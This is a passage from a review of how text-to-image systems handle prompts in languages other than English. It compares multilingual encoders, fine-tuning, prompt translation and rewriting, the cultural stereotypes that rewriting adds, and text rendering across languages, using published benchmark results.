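English results were only slightly worse. On 10,000 COCO captions, the similarity between picture and caption was 0.335, compared with 0.337 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a standard measure of image realism was also slightly worse. The other 17 languages scored between 0.312 and 0.328, with Hindi at 0.321, so the language gap almost disappears by this measure. However, the CLIP model that scored the pictures also has a text encoder based on XLM-R. If both encoders map a Hindi word to the same wrong meaning, a wrong picture can get a good score.

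*When Cultures Meet* (Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) later found a much larger gap when it tested the 18-language model on prompts such as "a Vietnamese girl wearing traditional attire" in front of the Golden Gate Bridge. The average similarity between picture and caption was 0.30 in English and 0.20 across German, Spanish, Hindi and Vietnamese, with Hindi lowest at 0.14. These prompts are harder than most COCO captions because they combine a person from one culture with a landmark from another. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, if an English-trained CLIP encoded the Hindi captions.

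### The gap inside multilingual CLIP models

Classifying photographs tests the encoder without a generator. Besides the two CLIP models described earlier, Geigle and colleagues tested ten others in 2023 and 2024, including AltCLIP. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that five of the multilingual models classified correctly. It groups the languages as before, by how many categories have a name in BabelNet in each language.

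| Model | English | 16 best-documented languages | 17 least-documented languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (large) | 76.95 | 52.23 | 13.77 |
| mSigLIP | 75.12 | 56.66 | 17.33 |
| AltCLIP | 73.36 | 33.97 | 12.67 |
| M-CLIP (large) | 52.34 | 40.07 | 19.80 |
| NLLB-SigLIP (large) | 51.96 | 39.75 | 40.61 |

The models that do best in English score at least 18 points lower even in well-documented languages. AltCLIP scores 39 points lower, partly because it doesn't support most of the languages in that group. It did far better in the nine languages it supports, on an easier test by Chen and colleagues. Given a photograph from a set of 1,000, the nine-language version ranked the right caption in its top ten 95.4 percent of the time in English and at least 91.7 percent in the seven other languages tested.

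Like AltCLIP, M-CLIP learned by imitating OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, but it scores 21 points lower in English. Chen and colleagues point out that M-CLIP's training method used only translations, with no English-English pairs.

NLLB-SigLIP's scores vary the least between languages. Its developer took the text encoder from NLLB, a translation model, and trained it on 100,000 captions translated into 200 languages. Having fewer categories to choose from raises its scores in the least-documented languages, but the other models have the same advantage and still score below 20 percent, so translated captions in rare languages clearly help. However, NLLB-SigLIP is much weaker in English than OpenCLIP or mSigLIP.

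PaMuk-Bench (November 2026) found a similar gap on whole captions. Gheorghe and colleagues replaced the text encoder of a CLIP model with XLM-R and repeated the search of COCO's photographs. In Hindi, 11.9 percent of the first ten results were relevant, up from none with the English-trained CLIP. In English, the figure was 20.6 percent. Fine-tuning the new encoder on Hindi captions raised the Hindi figure to 21.3 percent.

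### NeoBabel

A developer can also train the language and image parts together from the start. Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) did this with NeoBabel, which covers English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. It has about 2 billion parameters and no separate text encoder. They built it on Gemma-2, a multilingual language model from Google, and added 8,192 tokens for pieces of images to its vocabulary. A 256-by-256-pixel image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of image tokens, which follow the prompt's text tokens in one sequence.

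During training, the program hides some of the image tokens, and the model predicts them from the prompt and the tokens that remain visible:

$$L = -\sum_{j \in J} \log p(i_j \mid t, i_*)$$

Here $t$ is the prompt, $i_*$ is the partly hidden picture, and $J$ is the set of hidden positions. The loss is small when the model gives the correct image tokens a high probability. Because the text and image tokens pass through the same network, training on each picture can also change how the model processes Hindi or Persian text.

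The training data started as 39 million images with English captions or labels. Another AI model wrote new, detailed English captions for most of them. Derakhshani and colleagues then had 17 million of the captions and labels translated into the other five languages, which gave 124 million image-text pairs. Every image with a Hindi caption therefore has an English one too, so the model can't guess what a picture looks like from the language of its caption, as it can with web captions. If stray Hebrew captions taught Stable Diffusion to draw Israeli scenery, this data should prevent the same mistake, though Derakhshani and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

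The results come from translations of two English tests, which people checked and corrected. On m-GenEval, the translated GenEval, NeoBabel averaged 0.75 over the six languages, while BLIP3-o, the best rival and four times as large, averaged 0.64. On m-DPG, which uses long descriptions, NeoBabel scored 0.68 and BLIP3-o 0.59.

| Model | English | Chinese | Dutch | French | Hindi | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
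| Janus Pro (7 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BLIP3-o (8 billion) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| NeoBabel (2 billion) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Of the three models, NeoBabel is the weakest in English and the strongest in every other language. Derakhshani and colleagues argue that multilingual ability is not a trade-off, and NeoBabel and BLIP3-o both score 0.83 on the English GenEval prompts. But the models differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't show whether training on five other languages made NeoBabel worse in English. A better test would compare NeoBabel with an otherwise identical model trained only on the English captions.

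### Prompts that mix languages

Many people switch between languages within a sentence. Ye and colleagues show that AltDiffusion can draw from prompts that combine, for example, Thai and English, but they give only a few sample pictures. Derakhshani and colleagues measured this ability. They took the English m-DPG prompts and translated either the first or the second half of each into one of the other five languages. The score is the average similarity between the picture from the English prompt, $x_{\text{en}}$, and the pictures from the five mixed prompts, $x_l$:

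$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\cos\big(f(x_{\text{en}}), f(x_l)\big)$$

The function $f$ is an image encoder, either EVA-CLIP or DINOv2.

| Model | EVA-CLIP, English first | EVA-CLIP, English second | DINOv2, English first | DINOv2, English second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Janus Pro | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| BLIP3-o (8 billion) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
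| NeoBabel | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

NeoBabel leads in every column, although its training included no mixed prompts. However, a model can score fairly well by following the English half of each prompt and ignoring the rest. Show-o, a small English-trained model, scores only 0.04 on m-DPG in both Hindi and Persian, yet its EVA-CLIP scores on mixed prompts are close to BLIP3-o's. A stricter test would check whether the picture contains an object that appears only in the translated half.

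Janus Pro does noticeably worse when the English half comes second. These long descriptions often name the main subject first, so translating the first half may make it harder for the model to identify what the picture is about.

### Is a multilingual language model enough?

BLIP3-o and Janus Pro are also built on multilingual language models, but according to Derakhshani and colleagues, both learned to generate images only from English data. Their low scores in Hindi and Persian suggest that a language model's knowledge of a language doesn't automatically carry over to image generation.

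PaMuk-Bench supports this with results from Scale-RAE, a 2026 generator that takes its text vectors from Qwen, a multilingual language model. The table compares Scale-RAE's CLIPScores with those of Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose text encoders were trained mainly on English.

| Language | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Scale-RAE | Scale-RAE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.06 | 26.57 | not reported |
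| French | 25.08 | 23.47 | 25.88 |
| Italian | 23.48 | 21.22 | 25.74 |
| Romanian | 18.97 | 17.61 | 25.40 |
| Danish | 19.37 | 16.46 | 25.41 |
| Arabic | 6.75 | 12.25 | 25.17 |
| Hindi | 7.35 | 11.36 | 24.98 |

Before fine-tuning, Scale-RAE scores higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 in Arabic and Hindi but lower in the other four non-English languages. Even in Arabic and Hindi, its scores are less than half its English score. Qwen may capture the meaning of a Hindi prompt but still produce vectors unlike those for the English version, which leaves the image network with input it can't use well.

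The scores after fine-tuning fit this explanation. Gheorghe and colleagues left Scale-RAE's image network unchanged and trained Qwen to produce nearly the same vectors for a translated prompt as for the English original. Scores rose to 25.17 for Arabic prompts and 24.98 for Hindi, within 1.6 points of English. The image network could evidently draw the scenes once it received suitable vectors.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

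Gheorghe and colleagues used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which keeps a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner matrices. They set the inner dimension, or rank, to 16. For a $W$ of 1,024 by 1,024 entries, LoRA trains about 33,000 numbers instead of just over a million. Removing the addition restores the original model, so fine-tuning for Hindi need not damage English. The drawback is that this approach needs a separate addition for each language, and the user or the program has to choose the right one.

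For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-Sigma, Gheorghe and colleagues compared the output of the denoising network instead of the text vectors. With $D$ as the original model, $D'$ as the fine-tuned one and the same noisy latent $z_t$ for both, the loss for Hindi is

$$L = \big\|D'(z_t, t, y_{\text{Hindi}}) - D(z_t, t, y_{\text{English}})\big\|^2$$

The fine-tuned model learns to remove noise from an image for a Hindi prompt as the original model does for the equivalent English prompt. This training doesn't require Hindi speakers to write new captions for Indian photographs, but the model can't learn to draw anything that the original can't draw from English.

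The results differ widely between models:

| Model | Parts fine-tuned | Arabic, before and after | Hindi, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE | language model | 12.25 to 25.17 | 11.36 to 24.98 |
| PixArt-Sigma | text encoder | 4.91 to 19.42 | 6.22 to 23.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | text encoders | 6.75 to 17.41 | 7.35 to 18.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | text encoder and denoising network | 6.39 to 15.99 | 5.75 to 15.16 |

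The set-ups differ too much to isolate the encoder's effect, so the results don't establish that fine-tuning works best on a multilingual language model. Scale-RAE was trained to match the English text vectors directly, and a quarter of its training steps used English prompts to preserve its English. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained its text encoder alone for 1,500 steps, then together with part of the denoising network for another 4,500. It still uses CLIP's tokenizer, which probably cuts off many Hindi prompts, and fine-tuning can't recover words that never reach the encoder. PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3.5 received Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters.

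PixArt-Sigma is the clearest reason for caution. Its T5 encoder was trained mainly on English, yet after fine-tuning, the model's CLIPScore in Hindi is only 1.8 points below Scale-RAE's. Its Hindi pictures also score much higher than Scale-RAE's (9.73 against 3.30) on a program that predicts which pictures people prefer. Scale-RAE's CLIPScore lead is larger in Arabic, at 5.8 points.

The fine-tuning used only about 8,000 prompts per language, all COCO captions, and most of the test prompts are also COCO captions. These captions repeatedly mention the same everyday things, such as cats, trains and skateboards, so a model can improve greatly on this test by learning a limited vocabulary. No one has yet tested whether the fine-tuned models can draw less common concepts from Hindi words.

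## Translating or rewriting the prompt, and the gap in current systems

People who can't retrain an image generator can still change the text they give it. They can translate the prompt into English with a translation program, or have a language model rewrite it, usually at much greater length. Several commercial systems do this rewriting automatically. With either method, the result depends on how well the translation program or language model handles the user's language.

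### What translation fixes and what it loses

Translation avoids most of the trouble that CLIP-based models have with other languages. The English version of a Hindi prompt uses far fewer of CLIP's 75 tokens, and its words appear many times in the text encoder's training data. The method works with any generator and needs no new captions.

Translation can change a prompt's meaning because the translator has to choose one English wording without knowing what the user has in mind. Spanish "tienda" can mean a shop or a tent, and a short prompt may not show which. Translation can also drop gender. "Maestra" means a female teacher but is usually translated as "teacher", so the generator may draw a man. By contrast, Finnish and Turkish use one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so an English translation often has to add a gender that the original didn't specify.

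Translation can turn names into ordinary words. Ye and colleagues cite the Chinese painter Qi Baishi, whose given name may come out in English as "white stone". A generator that has learned his style from captions containing his name would then have no name in the prompt to link to that style. Ye and colleagues also note that mixed-language prompts are harder to translate.

### Translated prompts against a multilingual encoder

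Ye and colleagues tested how much is lost in translation by comparing two image generators. They gave AltDiffusion, their own 18-language model, captions in the original language. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 English versions of the same captions, translated by the open model NLLB-3B. They used 7,000 captions per language and measured how similar each picture was to the original caption with a multilingual CLIP model. The table shows results for seven of the languages.

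| Language | AltDiffusion, original caption | Stable Diffusion 2.1, translated caption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 0.324 | 0.291 | 0.033 |
| German | 0.359 | 0.347 | 0.012 |
| Hindi | 0.338 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.033 |
| Arabic | 0.346 | 0.298 | 0.048 |
| Spanish | 0.357 | 0.260 | 0.097 |
| Thai | 0.353 | 0.240 | 0.113 |

AltDiffusion scored higher in all 18 languages, including English, where it led by 0.033. In ten of the other 17 languages, its lead was no larger than that. Ye and colleagues take the scores as proof of better multilingual understanding, but translation errors can't explain the lead in English, where there was nothing to translate. The choice of captions might explain it, because the researchers used AltCLIP, a close relative of AltDiffusion's text encoder, to discard poorly matched pairs of captions and photographs.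 On English captions from COCO, Stable Diffusion was slightly ahead.

Thai and Spanish are the languages where translation is most likely to have done real damage. The Spanish result is odd because Spanish is one of the easier languages for translation programs, so a technical fault in the Spanish part of the test seems at least as likely as a real difficulty with translation.

Translation still looks like a large improvement for Stable Diffusion. It scored higher with translated captions than with English ones in 14 of the 17 languages. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but in PaMuk-Bench, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored only about a fifth as high with untranslated Hindi prompts as with English ones.

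A second test used prompts about paintings, literature, festivals, food, clothes and landmarks from different cultures, 50 per language. Three people per language chose between the two models' pictures, and a tie counted as half a win for each. AltDiffusion won in all 17 non-English languages, but its share of the wins ranged from 77 percent in Chinese to a near-even 51 percent in Turkish. When the prompt asked for a landscape by the Chinese painter Zhang Daqian, AltDiffusion's picture looked like a traditional Chinese painting and Stable Diffusion's like an oil painting. The test had no English comparison, so some of the preference may again have come from the image models and not the translation.

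### The same image model with and without translation

In *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by using one image model throughout. They took LAFITE, an older, single-pass image generator, gave it a multilingual CLIP text encoder and trained it on English captions only. They then prompted it with captions people had written in Chinese or German, or with Finnish captions from the web, either untranslated or translated into English.

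Their measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. A lower FID is better.

| Text given to the generator | Chinese | German | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions written by people | 14.35 | 16.68 | not available |
| Original captions, untranslated | 15.57 | 16.98 | 25.78 |
| Translation by Amazon Translate | 15.64 | 17.03 | 26.67 |
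| Translation by Marian, an academic system | 15.90 | 17.31 | 27.23 |

Translation did slightly worse in every language. In Chinese and German, the difference from Amazon's translations (0.07 and 0.05) could be chance, since repeating a related experiment with different random starting points changed the FID by about 0.04. The choice of translator mattered more. The worst of the four the researchers tried on Chinese had an FID of 17.26.

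FID is also a weak test of whether a model draws the right thing, because it compares whole sets of pictures. If the generator drew every picture perfectly but matched each one to the wrong caption, the FID would not change.

Li and colleagues also tried combining several translations, so that an error in one would do less harm. They took 12 English translations of each caption and trained a small network to combine them with the original:

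$$\tilde{h} = 0.8\,h_0 + 0.2\,c$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector of the original caption and $c$ is a weighted mixture based on how the translations differ from it. This brought the Chinese FID down to 14.52, close to the result for English captions written by people. A version with a single translation reached 14.9, so well over half of the improvement came from training the network on Chinese captions, and the other 11 translations accounted for the rest. Averaging the vectors without training made the pictures worse (FID 16.47).

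### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can add detail to a prompt as well as translate it. Google's Imagen 4 turned the English prompt "a couple" into about 120 words describing a man and a woman on a beach at sunset, including his linen shirt. Early versions of Stable Diffusion read prompts with CLIP, whose 75-token limit would fit only about half of that description, so rewriting at this length suits newer generators better.

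In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten prompts from three commercial systems. They used 280 everyday situations in English, such as "a living room", and repeated each one for 31 combinations of place and language, naming a country or territory and using a language spoken there.

DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 rewrote every prompt in English. Their image models therefore never received the user's Hindi or Arabic, which probably explains why DALL-E 3 did almost as well in Hindi as in English in the IndicTTI test. When the small language model GPT-5.4-nano rewrote prompts for OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-1.5, it left 52.6 percent of them in languages other than English, so the image model had to handle those languages itself.

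Rewriting fails when the language model can't interpret the prompt. In 2024 tests by Mittal and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT invented cultural scenes for prompts in Manipuri, Bodo and Santali. DALL-E 3's pictures for Santali prompts were no closer to the original photographs than Stable Diffusion's pictures for Hindi prompts.

This kind of failure is harder to notice than one in CLIP's encoder. The language model produces fluent English, the image model draws it well, and a program that compares the picture with the rewritten prompt detects no error. A message that the system doesn't support Santali would be more useful. Users can't easily check the rewritten prompt, because the systems that Urman and colleagues tested provide it to programmers but don't show it on their websites. xAI stopped providing it to programmers too around March 2026.

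### Stereotypes in the rewritten prompt

Rewriting can also add things that the user didn't ask for. DALL-E 3 rewrote an Arabic prompt about a person doing sports in Egypt so that the person was running along the Nile with pyramids in the background. It also added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt about an Australian opposition politician.

Urman and colleagues measured how far each system reduced a country to a few stock details. For each combination of language and country, they found the share of added words that were distinctive of it ("prevalence") and the share of prompts containing at least one of its ten most distinctive words ("spread"). The score is the average:

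$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

If 20 percent of the added words are distinctive and 90 percent of the prompts contain one of the top ten, the score is 0.55, the same score GPT-Image-1.5 got for Swedish prompts about Finland. Words such as "snow" and "pine" appeared in prompts about Finnish politics and advertising, and "alps" and "fondue" were typical additions for Switzerland.

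To test whether the rewriting caused stereotypes in the pictures, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites to two models that don't rewrite prompts, FLUX.2-dev and a fast version of SDXL. With the rewritten prompts, the same score, calculated from descriptions of the pictures, rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX. Kangaroos became typical of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, since the models drew details such as bindis even from the original prompts.

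These additions aren't failures of concept possession, because a runner in front of the pyramids is still a runner. The results also can't show whether a prompt's language alone can trigger the additions, because every non-English prompt named a place and the main causal test used only English prompts.

Some prompts produced no picture. DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of Chinese-language political prompts about China and 50 percent of Russian-language ones about Russia, compared with less than 17 percent for English-speaking countries. GPT-Image-1.5 refused far fewer, and Imagen 4 drew a picture for every prompt. Here too, the language and the country changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

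### Chinese and English in 2026

In the best current systems, the gap between Chinese and English has nearly closed. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts that exist in both languages. An AI judge, trained on more than 130,000 pictures that art-school graduates had graded, scored each generated picture on up to 56 features. A feature gets 60 points if it has no visible fault and 100 if it is excellent.

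OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first in both languages, with 64.7 in Chinese and 65.2 in English. The 18 models fell into the same five groups in each language, and the only change in order within the groups was that GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.0 swapped second and third place. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, made by Alibaba, which also built the test, was fifth both times.

Similar rankings alone wouldn't prove that the gap is small, because every model could lose the same number of points in Chinese. GPT Image 2's two scores are better evidence, but the overall score covers much more than whether the picture shows the right thing. It also includes beauty, realism and design, and the models differed most in the accuracy of text inside the picture.

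### Writing inside the picture

A system can fully understand a Hebrew prompt and still misspell the Hebrew on a sign it draws. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) tests spelling almost in isolation. It uses 300 posters, each in 12 languages, and asks a model to make a change such as replacing or adding a word. The instructions are always in English, and only the text on the poster and in the requested edit changes language. An AI judge scores each result from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria.

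English scored higher than the average of the other languages for all 12 systems, though by very different margins:

| System | English | Average of 11 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| GPT-image-1.5 | 4.05 | 3.53 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3.84 | 3.16 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 3.11 | 2.34 |

Scores fell most in Hebrew and Arabic and least in Dutch and Spanish. The pattern for prompts is similar, but the errors here are of a different kind. The largest losses were in the correct use of the script, while the layout of the posters suffered much less. One missing mark can change a word, as in Vietnamese, where "mẹ" means mother and "me" means tamarind. A low score in Hebrew here therefore doesn't mean that the system would draw the wrong animal from the Hebrew word for "dog".

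### Hindi, Thai and smaller languages

Commercial systems still handle Hindi and Thai prompts better than models that anyone can download. *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the November 2026 study, limited its open-weight models to English and Chinese and gives an example of a failure in the other two languages. Asked for a married couple spending their leisure time, HiDream-O1-Image drew a couple when the prompt was in English or Chinese, but not when it was in Thai or Hindi.

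HiDream received that prompt without its optional rewriting program. FLUX.2-dev and ideogram-4 also come with language models that can expand a prompt, and the full study used all three rewriters, but only in English and Chinese. Rewriting might therefore make some Hindi and Thai prompts work in open-weight models, as it did for Hindi in DALL-E 3.

The full study tested three commercial systems (GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash) in all four languages. It measured whether pictures of ordinary social situations lean towards certain values, such as equality or hierarchy, on a scale from -1 to 1. Switching from English to Hindi or Thai typically changed a score by 0.07 or 0.08, about as much as switching to Chinese. If the Hindi prompts had mostly produced unrelated scenes, the scores would probably have changed more. The small changes are only indirect evidence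 that the systems draw the right things, because the study didn't count missing objects or people.

The evidence for smaller languages is older. A 2024 test by Mittal and colleagues appears to be the latest to try a leading commercial system in languages such as Santali and Manipuri, and OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E 3. Holtermann and colleagues note that most image generators don't advertise multilingual support, so users often can't rely on a list of supported languages. Good results in Hindi don't show that a system works in smaller languages, since DALL-E 3 also did well in Hindi but failed in Santali.
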